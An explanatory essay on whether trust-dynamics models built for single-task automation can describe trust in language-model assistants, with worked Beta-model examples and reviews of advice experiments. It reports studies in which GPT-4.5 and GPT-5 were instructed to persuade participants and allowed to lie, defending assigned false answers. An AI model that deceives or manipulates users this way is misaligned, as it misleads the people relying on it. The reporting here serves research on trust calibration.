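# Do trust models built for single-task automation fit general-purpose language models?

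## How trust-dynamics models work and what they assume

A trust-dynamics model is an equation or algorithm that predicts how much a person will trust a machine after each interaction, given how much they trusted it before and what happened. Researchers have written such models since the early 1990s, first for people supervising industrial plants and later for drone operators, passengers in automated cars and people working beside robots. The aim is usually to build machines that adapt to their users. For example, a home robot that detected an unexpected drop in its owner's trust could try to regain it.

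Nearly all of these machines did one job. A general-purpose assistant is a language model system that one person uses for many kinds of task through one interface. It may draft a letter, explain a blood test and repair a spreadsheet in one afternoon, and its user may never learn whether the explanation of the blood test was right. An agent is a language model system that takes many steps and uses tools to finish a task with limited supervision, which makes its results even harder for the user to check. Whether the older equations can describe trust in these systems depends on what the equations assume.

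### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a user's expectation that a system will do what they need when they cannot be sure that it will. This definition follows Lee and See's (2004) review *Trust in automation*, which classes trust as an attitude and whose definition many later modellers adopted. Reliance is the user's behaviour towards the system's output, such as accepting, checking, editing or rejecting it. Calibration is the match between a user's trust and the system's reliability. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) expresses calibration using the probability that the system will succeed at a task and the user's estimate of that probability. A user overtrusts the system when their estimate is too high and undertrusts it when their estimate is too low.

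Suppose two guards watch camera images with the help of a detector that is right seven times in ten. Ana expects it to be right nine times in ten, but she checks every image herself because she would lose her job if she missed an intruder. Ben's trust is well calibrated, since he expects seven in ten, but he has forty screens to watch, so he accepts every verdict, including the wrong ones. Ana trusts the detector more than Ben does but relies on it less.

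Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance, which also depends on workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own ability. Trust and reliance can differ with language models too. In think-aloud sessions and interviews, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found students who credited human teaching staff with more expertise than AI systems but turned to the AI systems more. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people accept a system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and argue that trust ratings are a poor guide to this. Experimenters have still often failed to separate trust from reliance. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), they usually test calibrated trust by varying how trustworthy a tool is and counting how often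 people follow it, which measures reliance.

### The typical experiment

The experiments behind the models share a pattern that goes back to a 1992 study by Lee and Moray, described in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021). Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could leave on automatic or control by hand. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. The experimenters made a pump fail on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

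Yang and colleagues' own experiment is a cleaner example. Their 75 participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes on a distracting writing task. They then completed 40 trials with the same format. In each trial, the participant saw two pictures, chose the one they remembered and rated their confidence. An automated aid then suggested left or right, the participant made a final choice, and the screen showed whether that choice was correct. Because there were only two pictures, the participant could also tell whether the aid had been right. Finally, the participant marked their trust in the aid on a line from no trust to complete trust, scored from 0 to 100. The aid was right on 70, 80 or 90 percent of trials, depending on the group. The 40 trials took laboratory participants about nine minutes on average.

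Correct advice raised trust by averages that ranged from 1.2 points, when it confirmed a participant's choice, to 1.9, when it corrected a mistake. Wrong advice lowered trust by averages that ranged from 3.7 points, when the participant ignored it and got the trial right, to 5.0, when it led them to abandon a right answer. Even in such a simple task, people therefore responded to how the trial ended and whether they had needed help, as well as to whether the machine succeeded.

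### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, condensed this kind of result into a very small model. It keeps two running totals for each user: α for good experiences with the machine and β for bad ones. Trust is the good share of the whole:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success increases only α, by a fixed amount w_s, and each failure increases only β, by a fixed amount w_f. The model therefore describes a person with only four numbers: the two weights and the starting values of α and β, which represent the person's initial attitude.

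The name comes from the Beta distribution, a family of probability curves from 0 to 1. Guo and Yang treat the trust a person reports after a trial as a random draw from a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, whose mean is α/(α+β). The model therefore gives a margin of uncertainty with its prediction, which narrows as α and β grow.

For example, a user might start with α = 6 and β = 4, with a weight of 1 for each success and 3 for each failure.

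| Situation | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| After one success | 7 | 4 | 0.64 |
| After one failure instead | 6 | 7 | 0.46 |
| After ten successes from the start | 16 | 4 | 0.80 |
| After those ten successes and one failure | 16 | 7 | 0.70 |

Guo and Yang chose this form because it reproduces three regularities from earlier experiments, which Yang and colleagues call continuity, negativity bias and stabilization. Continuity means that a person's current trust depends on their trust a moment earlier. The model has this property because its totals carry over from trial to trial.

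Negativity bias means that failures move trust more than successes do. At the start of the example, a failure lowers trust by 0.14 and a success raises it by only 0.04. Most of that difference comes from the weights, but some of it arises because a user with high trust has more to lose than to gain. With both weights set to 1, a user at α = 8 and β = 2 would still lose 0.07 after a failure and gain 0.02 after a success. At low trust, a user has less to lose, so a success can move trust more than a failure even when failures have the larger weight. If α and β sum to ten and the weights are 1 for a success and 3 for a failure, this happens once trust is below about 0.28.

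Stabilization means that trust changes less as a user gains experience with the same machine. Each new event adds a fixed amount to growing totals, so its effect shrinks. In the example, the first failure lowers trust by 0.14, and a failure after ten successes lowers it by 0.10. If the user had seen 90 successes and 10 failures, trust would be 0.74 and the next failure would lower it by less than 0.02.

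The model also determines where trust settles. If the machine succeeds with a constant probability r, the starting values eventually cease to matter and trust approaches

r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

For a machine that is right nine times in ten and a user with weights 1 and 3, the limit is 0.75. The limit equals the machine's reliability only if the two weights are equal, or if the machine always succeeds or always fails. A user with w_f larger than w_s permanently undertrusts an imperfect machine. The trust scores at the end of Yang and colleagues' 40 trials fit this pattern. They were about 57, 74 and 82 out of 100 for aids that were right 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time. The comparison is loose, though, because the models treat trust scores and expected reliability as interchangeable, and a person who marks 82 on a line that ends in complete trust may not expect the aid to be right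 82 percent of the time.

Studies differ in how unequal the weights are. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) fitted a version of the model to people working with a robot that moved tiles and found weights of 3.79 for success and 4.54 for failure, a much milder asymmetry than the three-to-one ratio in the example. With the fitted weights, trust in a machine that is right nine times in ten would settle at 0.88.

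### How well the model predicts

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an earlier experiment with 39 people. Each participant steered four simulated drones with a joystick while searching the drones' camera images for threats, and could see only one of the two displays at a time. An automatic detector, again correct 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, raised an alert when it registered a threat. Participants completed 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust after each one.

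Guo and Yang treated each of the 39 participants in turn as the newcomer. They used the other 38 people's data to estimate how the four numbers typically vary, and adjusted the numbers to fit the newcomer's ratings on the first ten trials and one rating in every ten after that. They predicted the newcomer's trust ratings from the eleventh trial on. The average error (a root mean square, which gives large misses more weight) was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1. On the same data, the error was 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for OPTIMo, Xu and Dudek's model of a supervisor's trust in a robot.

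Xu and Dudek designed OPTIMo to use the supervisor's interventions as evidence about trust. It might well have done better in this comparison with that input, which Guo and Yang removed so that all three models would work from the machine's performance alone. The Beta model was accurate partly because people rated their trust in the machine. Its error was 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with a rating every twenty-fifth. Each newcomer was a different person, but the job and the kind of machine were always the same, so the test doesn't show how the model would perform if either changed.

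Not everyone behaved as the equations require. Guo and Yang sorted the 39 participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" followed the model closely, "oscillators" reported trust that rose and fell throughout, and "disbelievers" reported hardly any trust whatever the drones did. Four participants gave very low ratings almost from beginning to end.

### A linear alternative, and other families

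Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, use a linear Gaussian model instead. Trust after an event is a·(trust before) + b, plus normally distributed noise, and each kind of event has its own a, b and noise level. They estimated these from 222 people who watched videos of a robot arm clearing three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. At each step, participants chose whether to let the robot proceed or step in, and then rated their trust from 1 to 7. Trust rose when the robot succeeded, fell when it failed (further if trust had been high), and stayed level or slipped a little when the person stepped in. Because each event has its own coefficients, dropping a glass can lower trust more than dropping a bottle, which the basic Beta model cannot express. However, the linear model does not account for how much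 experience lies behind a given level of trust. In the Beta model, with the weights of the earlier example, a user with α = 6 and β = 4 falls from 0.60 to 0.46 after a failure, while a user with α = 60 and β = 40 falls only to 0.58. In the linear model, two users with equal trust react alike, however much experience each has with the robot. Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that this omission matters, since the same success raised trust more early in the task than late.

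*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) covers several other families of models, including time-series regressions such as Lee and Moray's, step functions that jump between levels of trust, and Bayesian networks such as OPTIMo. It also covers models from decision field theory, in which a preference for automatic over manual control builds up with experience. More recent work adds hidden Markov models, which treat trust as an unseen state that switches between high and low, as in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), and a few models that represent trust across several tasks.

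### Five assumptions

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues think that Guo and Yang's model could extend to other settings, provided that someone records how the machine performs and how much the user trusts it. This condition is easy to meet in a laboratory, because the experimenter decides what counts as a success and shows it to the participant. With a chatbot, there may be nobody to do this. The equations also make five assumptions, and the condition covers only part of them.

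1. The user sees the outcome. Every update in the Beta model begins with a success or a failure that the user has observed, and Guo and Yang list the immediate availability of this result among their model's limitations. Even with older machines the condition could lapse. Lee and See point out that an operator who switches an automatic controller off no longer sees how it would have performed, which may be one reason why trust recovers incompletely after a fault has gone.

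2. The outcome is binary. The machine's performance on each trial enters the Beta model as 1 or 0, with no value for an answer that is mostly right. The limit is one of convenience, and Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, a version for teams of people and drones, replaced the single success with the share of correct detections out of ten. That still requires ten verdicts, each of them plainly right or wrong.

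3. There is one task. A single pair of totals holds everything the user has learned about the machine, so a success at anything counts equally toward trust in everything. For a detector that only detects, this does no harm. Chen and colleagues, whose robot only cleared tables, already conceded that one trust value for a whole system might be less accurate than separate values for its different functions.

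4. Trust maps simply onto reliance. The Beta model predicts a rating and is silent on what the user will do, so anyone who wants to predict behaviour has to add a rule. Chen and colleagues did so. In their rule the chance that a person lets the robot proceed depends on trust and on what a success or a failure would be worth, and it fitted people's choices only slightly better than a rule without trust (a log-likelihood of −153.4 against −156.4, where higher is better). Their participants had two options, to step in or stay out. Much of the research on AI advice is just as narrow: *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people seeking health information from language models, observes that much of the literature uses tasks with a verifiable answer and a recommendation to accept or reject.

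5. The system does not change. Guo and Yang assume a constant reliability, and Chen and colleagues a robot with fixed abilities. In the Beta model this assumption is tied to stabilization, because totals that have grown large respond slowly to news. Take again the user who has seen 90 successes and 10 failures and whose trust stands at 0.74. If an update left the machine failing half the time, ten more trials would bring that trust down only to 0.67, although the level at which it would eventually settle is 0.25.

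## When users cannot see whether an answer was right

The Beta model requires each use to be recorded as a success or a failure, but someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together usually doesn't find out whether the answer was right.

The true outcome is whether the answer was right. The perceived outcome is whether the user thinks it was right, and the two can differ. Sometimes there is no perceived outcome, because the user acts on the answer without ever forming a view of whether it was right. Outcome feedback is information from outside the system about whether its answer was right. When users have this feedback and believe it, the perceived outcome matches the true one, and a modeller can use a single number for both.

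Users of language models often lack outcome feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) list several reasons. People mostly consult these systems about things they don't already know, which makes mistakes hard to notice. The results of financial or dietary advice arrive late. A job application can fail for many reasons besides the assistant's advice, and some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer.

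### How much of a difference users can see

Suppose a system is right with probability a. When its answer is right, the user judges it right with probability h. When its answer is wrong, the user still judges it right with probability f. The share of answers that look right to the user is then

perceived success rate = a·h + (1 − a)·f

The first term covers the right answers that the user recognises, and the second covers the errors that the user misses. If the same user judges two systems with accuracies a₁ and a₂, and h and f are the same for both, their perceived success rates differ by

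(a₁ − a₂)·(h − f)

The difference in accuracy that the user sees is therefore the true difference multiplied by h − f. The user sees the whole difference with perfect outcome feedback, when h is 1 and f is 0, and none of it if they cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, when h equals f.

A user with h = 0.90 and f = 0.85 accepts most answers and is only slightly more suspicious of wrong ones. This user would accept as right 90 percent of the answers from a system that is always right and 85 percent from one that is always wrong. Even with perfect records, the user would need nearly 700 answers from each system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. For two more realistic systems, with accuracies of 95 and 75 percent, the acceptance rates would differ by only one percentage point.

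These rates can replace the true success rate in the Beta model. For a user with a weight of 1 for each success and 3 for each failure, trust would eventually settle at 0.75 for the system that is always right and 0.65 for the system that is always wrong. With outcome feedback, the same user's trust would approach 1 for the first system and 0 for the second. This is because every error the user misses counts as a success in the model and raises trust as much as a right answer does.

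### Four experiments with and without feedback

Jones and colleagues tested how people's reliance on an assistant changes when feedback disappears. In their first experiment, 123 psychology undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether all the planets in the solar system would fit between the Earth and the Moon. The students rated their confidence in each answer and got 49 percent right, about the same as guessing. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" by text message and answered them again.

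The advisor was GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI language model. For each question, Jones and colleagues gave it an answer to defend, told it to persuade the student and allowed it to lie. The first four conversations established its track record: a helpful advisor argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed advisor in two and an unhelpful advisor in none. After each conversation, the student answered again and then saw the correct answer.

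The fifth conversation measured reliance. The assistant always argued against the student's first answer, right or wrong, on a question the student had felt unsure about (average confidence was 21 percent). The helpful assistant persuaded 95 percent of students, the mixed one 80 percent and the unhelpful one 61 percent. The difference between the helpful and unhelpful assistants was statistically significant, but the mixed assistant did not differ reliably from either. The researchers estimated that students this unsure would have switched about 40 percent of the time by chance, so the unhelpful assistant still had considerable influence after making four errors in a row that students knew about.

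For the second experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited 128 more students and kept the design the same, except that the screen no longer showed the correct answers. The three assistants now persuaded 90, 88 and 89 percent. Four wrong answers in a row had not made the unhelpful assistant less persuasive. The researchers had expected students to pick up indirect signs of unreliability, such as contradictions or strained arguments, and to rely on the helpful assistant more.

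The first two experiments took place at different times, so the students might have differed in some other way. The third experiment removed this problem by assigning 420 students at random to receive feedback or not. It also tested persuasion under harder conditions, because the final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95 percent, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Half the students conversed with the assistant as before, while the others saw a single line from "the LLM Assistant" stating an answer, with no argument.

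| Final question | Assistant's track record | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, conversation (experiments 1 and 2) | Helpful | 95% | 90% |
| | Mixed | 80% | 88% |
| | Unhelpful | 61% | 89% |
| Student confident and right, conversation (experiment 3) | Helpful | 67% | 38% |
| | Unhelpful | 21% | 48% |
| Student confident and right, one-line hint (experiment 3) | Helpful | 25% | 19% |
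| | Unhelpful | 6% | 16% |

The main result held up. In conversations with feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded 67 percent of students and the unhelpful one 21 percent. Without feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded 38 percent and the unhelpful one 48 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Overall, conversations persuaded 42 percent of students, while hints persuaded 17 percent. With feedback, however, a good record helped both, and Jones and colleagues found no significant difference in how much it helped. They suggest that students may have learned how well the assistant's answer predicted the right one, as they might with any other indicator, without developing a special kind of trust through conversation. This gives the older models some support, because a student who learns from feedback how often a hint is right is doing much the same thing as a participant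 who learns how often a threat detector is right. The confidence data are less clear-cut, because a good record increased the shift in students' confidence towards the assistant's answer by 37 percentage points in conversations and by 18 with hints, a large difference that was only just statistically significant.

### High trust from the start

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared a language model with human advisors. They recruited adults in the United States through the online research platform Prolific. Of the 263 people who made decisions, 140 talked to GPT-5 and 123 to another participant. The human advisors received the same instructions as the model, including which answer to defend, whether or not they agreed with it. Everyone who made decisions received feedback, and the advisor was either helpful or mixed.

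Across all conversations, people agreed with the language model 83 percent of the time and with human advisors 65 percent of the time. When the advisor disagreed with them on the first question, before it had a track record, 83 percent of people adopted the language model's answer and 50 percent adopted the human's. On the final question, the helpful language model persuaded 90 percent of people and the mixed one persuaded 55 percent. The helpful human advisors persuaded 51 percent and the mixed ones 45 percent, which was not a significant difference.

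Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it when they see failures, rather than building it up from successes. Their planned comparison supports this, since the rise in persuasion from 83 to 90 percent after a perfect record was not significant. But it understates the effect of a good record, because true answers were easier to defend and made up most of the answers defended on the first question, compared with half on the final question. When the researchers compared the final question with first questions from the mixed condition, where the advisor's answer could also be true or false, persuasion rose from 74 to 90 percent. That rise was just significant, and it was not significant with a different baseline. People probably do gain some trust from successes, but their trust starts so high that it can't rise much further.

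The Beta model can produce this pattern unchanged. If a user starts at 0.74 (α = 7.4, β = 2.6) and the weights stay at 1 and 3, four successes raise trust to 0.81, four failures lower it to 0.34, and two of each lower it to 0.52. The 0.52 is close to the 55 percent of people whom the mixed language model persuaded, and the 0.81 is somewhat below the 90 percent for the helpful one. The comparison is rough, because the weights come from an invented example and the share of people who accept an answer measures reliance, not trust. Still, it suggests that the Beta model can accommodate high initial trust as long as users receive feedback.

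The trust model fits human advisors less well. A user who starts at 0.50 with the same total of ten would reach 0.64 after four successes and 0.39 after two successes and two failures, a much wider gap than the one between 51 and 45 percent. The same record seems to count for less when it belongs to a person. One explanation from Jones and colleagues is that people regard a language model as more consistent, so its past answers are a better guide to its future ones. Another is that the human advisors often explained right answers badly. When defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the language model.

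### Two ways to repair the Beta model

The Beta model counts successes and failures, so it has no data to use when users get no outcome feedback. One fix is to use perceived outcomes, counting an answer as a success if the user judges it right. Another is to wait for feedback before updating the model. These fixes lead to different predictions, and Jones and colleagues' data can help choose between them.

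The earlier user, with h = 0.90 and f = 0.85, starts from α = 6 and β = 4 with weights of 1 and 3. If the trust model counts perceived outcomes, four answers raise this user's trust from 0.60 to about 0.65 when the system is always right and to about 0.62 when it is always wrong. Trust rises because the user accepts most answers and records them as successes. It would fall only if it started above the level where it eventually settles. If the trust model makes no update, trust stays at 0.60 with either system.

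The second repair better fits how persuasion changed during the experiments. In the second experiment, persuasion did not change systematically over the four opening questions with any of the three assistants. The one exception came in the third experiment, among students who talked to the helpful assistant and received no feedback. Their rate of persuasion rose from 65 to 100 percent over the opening questions, then dropped to 38 percent on the final one. Perceived outcomes might explain the rise, but they should also have raised persuasion by the unhelpful assistant, and they did not. The 100 percent figure comes from only 18 conversations. The later drop is weak evidence about trust, because students were most confident on the final question and the assistant was always wrong on it.

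A flat line is weak evidence by itself, because the predicted rise is small and reliance started high. Students' judgments of individual answers are a better test. In the second experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them on an opening question, 83 percent accepted the helpful assistant's answer and 53 percent accepted the unhelpful assistant's. Students therefore rejected many of the false answers even without feedback. If they had counted each rejected answer as a failure by the assistant, they should have trusted the unhelpful assistant less by the end.

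The size of that effect depends on the other half of the opening questions, where the assistant agreed with the student. If students accepted every answer they already agreed with, h would be about 0.92 and f about 0.77. With trust again starting at 0.60, the Beta model would then predict trust of 0.66 after four conversations with the helpful assistant and 0.57 after four with the unhelpful one. Yet on the final question, the helpful assistant persuaded 90 percent of students and the unhelpful one 89 percent. The third experiment showed the same pattern. When students without feedback disagreed with the assistant on the opening questions, they accepted 81 percent of true answers and 48 percent of false ones, but the unhelpful assistant was, if anything, more persuasive at the end.

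Jones and colleagues suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Without feedback, rejecting an answer did not lower their reliance on the assistant that gave it. The first repair cannot represent this because it counts every rejection as a failure.

Even so, the case for making no update is inconclusive. In the second experiment, persuasion was so close to its maximum that a small benefit from a good record might not have shown. In the third, the relevant comparison involved 97 students, too few to rule out an advantage of about ten percentage points for the helpful assistant.

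The students' ratings also point to some learning. The Beta model predicts ratings of trust, and Jones and colleagues collected ratings only once, at the end. Students rated how often the advisor had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. Without feedback, in the second experiment, they gave the helpful assistant 3.0 and both others 4.0, a significant difference. With feedback, in the first experiment, the scores had been 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6. Students also rated how likely they would be to follow the advisor in a real situation. Those without feedback gave 4.5 for the helpful assistant and 3.9 for the others, but this difference was not reliable. Assuming no update is therefore the better approximation for reliance, but it slightly understates how much beliefs change. A model could allow for both by giving a perceived outcome much less weight than one that feedback has confirmed.

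### What affects h and f

The values of h and f depend on how sure the user is beforehand. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations with language models from all four experiments in which the truth of the assistant's answer did not depend on its record. They then modelled how often people gave up their own answer. They estimated that, among people who were 50 percent confident, 83 percent would switch from a wrong answer to a right one and 82 percent from a right answer to a wrong one. At 90 percent confidence, the estimates were 77 and 60 percent.

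If we treat accepting an answer as judging it right, these figures estimate h and f for questions on which the user and the assistant disagree. The difference h − f is about 0.01 for the less confident users and 0.17 for the more confident ones, so the invented user with a difference of 0.05 lies between them. People who ask for help because they don't know the answer are probably closer to 0.01.

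The conversation itself also mattered. Without feedback, students in the third experiment who saw only a hint accepted false answers about as often as true ones (32 and 25 percent), so the answers alone did not reveal which were wrong. In conversation, a student could ask questions and sometimes make the assistant back down. Language models backed down in 8 percent of the conversations in which they defended a false answer, and in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended a true one. A model that backed down rarely persuaded the student. Backing down gives the user some evidence of an error without an outside source, although it is less dependable than feedback.

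### People who judge advisors well without feedback

Older research on advice seems to contradict these results. According to Jones and colleagues, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people could learn how good an advisor was without explicit feedback. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form opinions of advisors quickly and revise them unevenly, so that an advisor may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one, which agrees with the negativity bias in the Beta model.

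Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) provide more detailed evidence in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*. In their first experiment, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which contained more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 71 percent of the time. After each judgment, one of four virtual advisors gave an opinion, and the participant could revise their answer. Two advisors were right on 80 percent of trials and two on 60 percent. Participants received advice from each advisor about 100 times. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong.

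Even participants who received no feedback on individual trials relied more on the accurate advisors. They also tended to rate these advisors as more competent, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance when Pescetelli and Yeung analysed this group alone.

A user can learn this much from agreement. Suppose a user is right with probability c on two-option questions and treats advice as right whenever it matches their own first answer. If the user and the advisor make their errors independently, h equals c and f equals 1 − c. The perceived success rate becomes

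a·c + (1 − a)·(1 − c)

which is the formula that Pescetelli and Yeung use for the rate of agreement. The difference h − f is now 2c − 1, so users who know more can tell advisors apart more easily. For someone who is right 71 percent of the time, an advisor with 80 percent accuracy agrees about 63 percent of the time and one with 60 percent accuracy about 54 percent. Over a hundred encounters with each, a person may well notice.

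Jones and colleagues reply that their design removed this information. On the four opening questions, each student had been right twice and wrong twice, and every assistant agreed with the student twice. In the formula, c is 0.5 and h − f is zero, so students could not have identified the better assistant by counting agreements. In response to Yaniv and Kleinberger, Jones and colleagues point to the form of the advice. In that research, people estimated the years of historical events, and advisors gave a year and a range. An advisor who dates the United States Constitution to 1450 looks incompetent even to someone who does not know the exact year, and a very wide range suggests ignorance. A choice between two answers contains fewer such clues, and a fluent explanation can make a poor answer seem plausible.

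The reply resolves most of the contradiction, but it also limits how widely the new results apply. Outside the laboratory, a programmer or a doctor who is usually right about their own field can learn something from how often an assistant agrees with them, and they have far more than four chances to do so. A user who knows nothing about the subject is closer to the students' position.

But agreement can mislead even knowledgeable users if the system makes the same mistakes they do. Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, with another 46 people, separated accuracy from agreement. One advisor was right 80 percent of the time but agreed with the participant only 60 percent of the time, and another was right 60 percent of the time but agreed 80 percent of the time. Without feedback, participants rated advisors by how often the advisors agreed with them. Accuracy made no detectable difference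 to the ratings and had only a small effect on how far participants followed the advice.

In the formula, h and f were no longer the same for every advisor. A participant who judged answers purely by agreement would have missed about 63 percent of the less accurate advisor's errors and 25 percent of the more accurate advisor's, so the less accurate one would have looked right more often. The result (a₁ − a₂)·(h − f), in which the gap between two systems shrinks but their order is preserved, therefore holds only when a user is equally good at judging both. A language model that repeats a common misconception could gain trust from everyone who holds it.

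Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people also take their own confidence into account. When users are certain, advice seems to them almost certainly right if it agrees with them and almost certainly wrong if it doesn't. When they are unsure, agreement or disagreement reveals little about whether the advice is right. In their third experiment, which supports this idea, 48 people received advice from three advisors that were equally accurate and agreed with them equally often overall, differing only in when they agreed. Participants without feedback gave the highest ratings to the advisor that agreed most often when they were confident, although its lead was significant over only one of the other two. Participants with feedback gave it the lowest ratings, perhaps because it told them little they did not already know.

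This suggests a third repair, in which α grows by the user's confidence that the advice was right and β by their confidence that it was wrong, each multiplied by its weight. On Jones and colleagues' opening questions, students felt very sure of their answers, and in every group the assistant agreed with them twice and disagreed twice. The repaired model would therefore record about two successes and two failures for every assistant. It correctly predicts that the helpful and unhelpful assistants end up equal. It also predicts a fall from 0.74 to about 0.52 with weights of 1 and 3, or to 0.67 with equal weights, but persuasion did not fall in the second experiment. Once the assistant had talked students out of their first answers, they may have stopped using those answers as a standard.

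### How far the results extend

The finding that reliance does not follow accuracy when users get no feedback comes entirely from undergraduates at one American university. The fourth experiment included a broader group of adults, but all of them received feedback. No one earned money for right answers, and people with more at stake might have examined the arguments more carefully. Each participant had five short conversations in one session. Regular users of an assistant may have hundreds over several months, and even a weak signal from perceived outcomes could add up over that time.

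Jones and colleagues also used unusual assistants, which had instructions to persuade and always disagreed with the participant on the final question. An ordinary assistant makes most of its errors by accident, among many right answers, and may express doubt when it is unsure. Such errors might be easier to notice than a deliberate case for a false answer, or they might equally be harder, because users who find most answers good have less reason to look for errors.

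Feedback in these experiments was either authoritative and immediate or absent. Everyday feedback often falls between the two, as when a friend doubts an answer or a recipe turns out badly for reasons the cook cannot identify. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) warns that even corrective feedback about an AI system can repeatedly fail to change the beliefs people report. This may happen because early results anchor later judgments or because people tire of giving ratings. A model that lowers trust by the full amount for a failure whenever a user receives a correction could therefore overestimate how quickly trust falls.

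## What counts as success when an answer is partly right

A user who knows exactly which parts of an answer were wrong may still not know whether to count it as a success. The Beta model requires each outcome to be classed as a success or a failure, but the outcome of a language model's answer may be graded, meaning better or worse rather than right or wrong, as with a translation that has two clumsy sentences. It may be ambiguous, meaning that competent judges disagree, as when one experienced editor finds a summary of a quarrel fair and another finds it slanted. Or it may have several dimensions, as with a medical note that is accurate in every line but leaves out the patient's allergy.

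Users recognise several kinds of mistake. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 adults in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, asking how often generative AI made each of five kinds. About 21 percent said it often got facts wrong, and the same share said it often made statements experts would not agree with. The other three kinds were inventing things that don't exist, ignoring instructions, and making typos or grammatical errors. An answer that ignores instructions can be useless even if everything in it is true.

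Even specialists in classifying errors have to choose what counts as one. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for finding errors in summaries of conversations, requires its users to decide how much incompleteness to look for and whether a distorted viewpoint is an error.

### One false claim in ten

Suppose someone asks an assistant about visiting a museum, and the answer makes ten claims about things like opening hours, ticket prices and the nearest tram. The visitor later learns that nine were true and one was false. As before, trust starts at 0.60, with α = 6, β = 4 and weights of 1 for a success and 3 for a failure.

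A strict rule counts an answer with any error as a failure, and a lenient rule counts a mostly right answer as a success. A proportional rule splits the answer between the success total α and the failure total β. If a share s of the claims is right, α grows by s·w_s and β by (1 − s)·w_f, where w_s and w_f are the weights given to a full success and a full failure. A claim-by-claim rule counts each claim separately, so an answer with nine right claims and one wrong one adds nine successes and one failure.

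| Scoring rule | α | β | Trust after this answer | Eventual trust if every answer is like this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: one failure | 6 | 7 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Proportional: nine tenths of a success | 6.9 | 4.3 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Lenient: one success | 7 | 4 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Claim by claim: ten outcomes | 15 | 7 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The scoring rule therefore determines whether trust rises or falls, and over many answers one rule can lead to complete trust where another leads to none. The equations take scored outcomes as input, so they can't be used to choose the rule.

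The proportional and claim-by-claim rules lead to the same eventual trust because they add to α and β in the same ratio, but the claim-by-claim rule gets there faster. Scoring one ten-claim answer claim by claim changes trust as much as scoring ten such answers proportionally. Long answers therefore count for more than short ones, and new answers soon have little effect on trust. The claim-by-claim rule also requires someone to decide where one claim ends and the next begins.

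The drone-team version of the Beta model uses the proportional rule, whose effect depends on where trust starts. When trust starts at 0.60, it rises only if more than about 82 percent of the claims are right. A user who starts at 0.80 (α = 8, β = 2) would lose a little trust after the same museum answer.

None of the four rules depends on which claim was false. A wrong founding date for the museum does no harm, but a wrong closing day sends the visitor there when it is closed. A modeller could allow for this by multiplying w_f by the severity of the error. In the example, both the proportional and the claim-by-claim rule would then lower trust if the false claim were weighted more than twice as heavily as an ordinary error.

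Ambiguous outcomes need different treatment, even when the score is the same. If six in ten specialists would endorse a piece of advice, the proportional rule sets s to 0.6 and lowers trust to 0.56. But a user who consults only one specialist may end up with trust of 0.64 if the specialist approves, or 0.46 if not. Two users given the same advice could therefore change their trust in opposite directions without either making a mistake.

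### Lee and Moray's graded model

Not all of the older models were binary. Guo and Yang leave performance on several levels, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", to future research, but Lee and Moray had already used graded measures in their 1992 study of the pasteurization plant. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reprint the equation, which with its coefficients multiplied out is

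trust now = 0.570·(trust before) + 0.062·(performance now) − 0.013·(performance before) − 0.740·(fault now) + 0.296·(fault before)

Trust runs from 1 to 10. Performance is a percentage of the best result the operator and automation could achieve together. The fault term measures how far a control departed from the operator's setting. Its codes of 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand for average departures of 15, 20, 30 and 35 percent.

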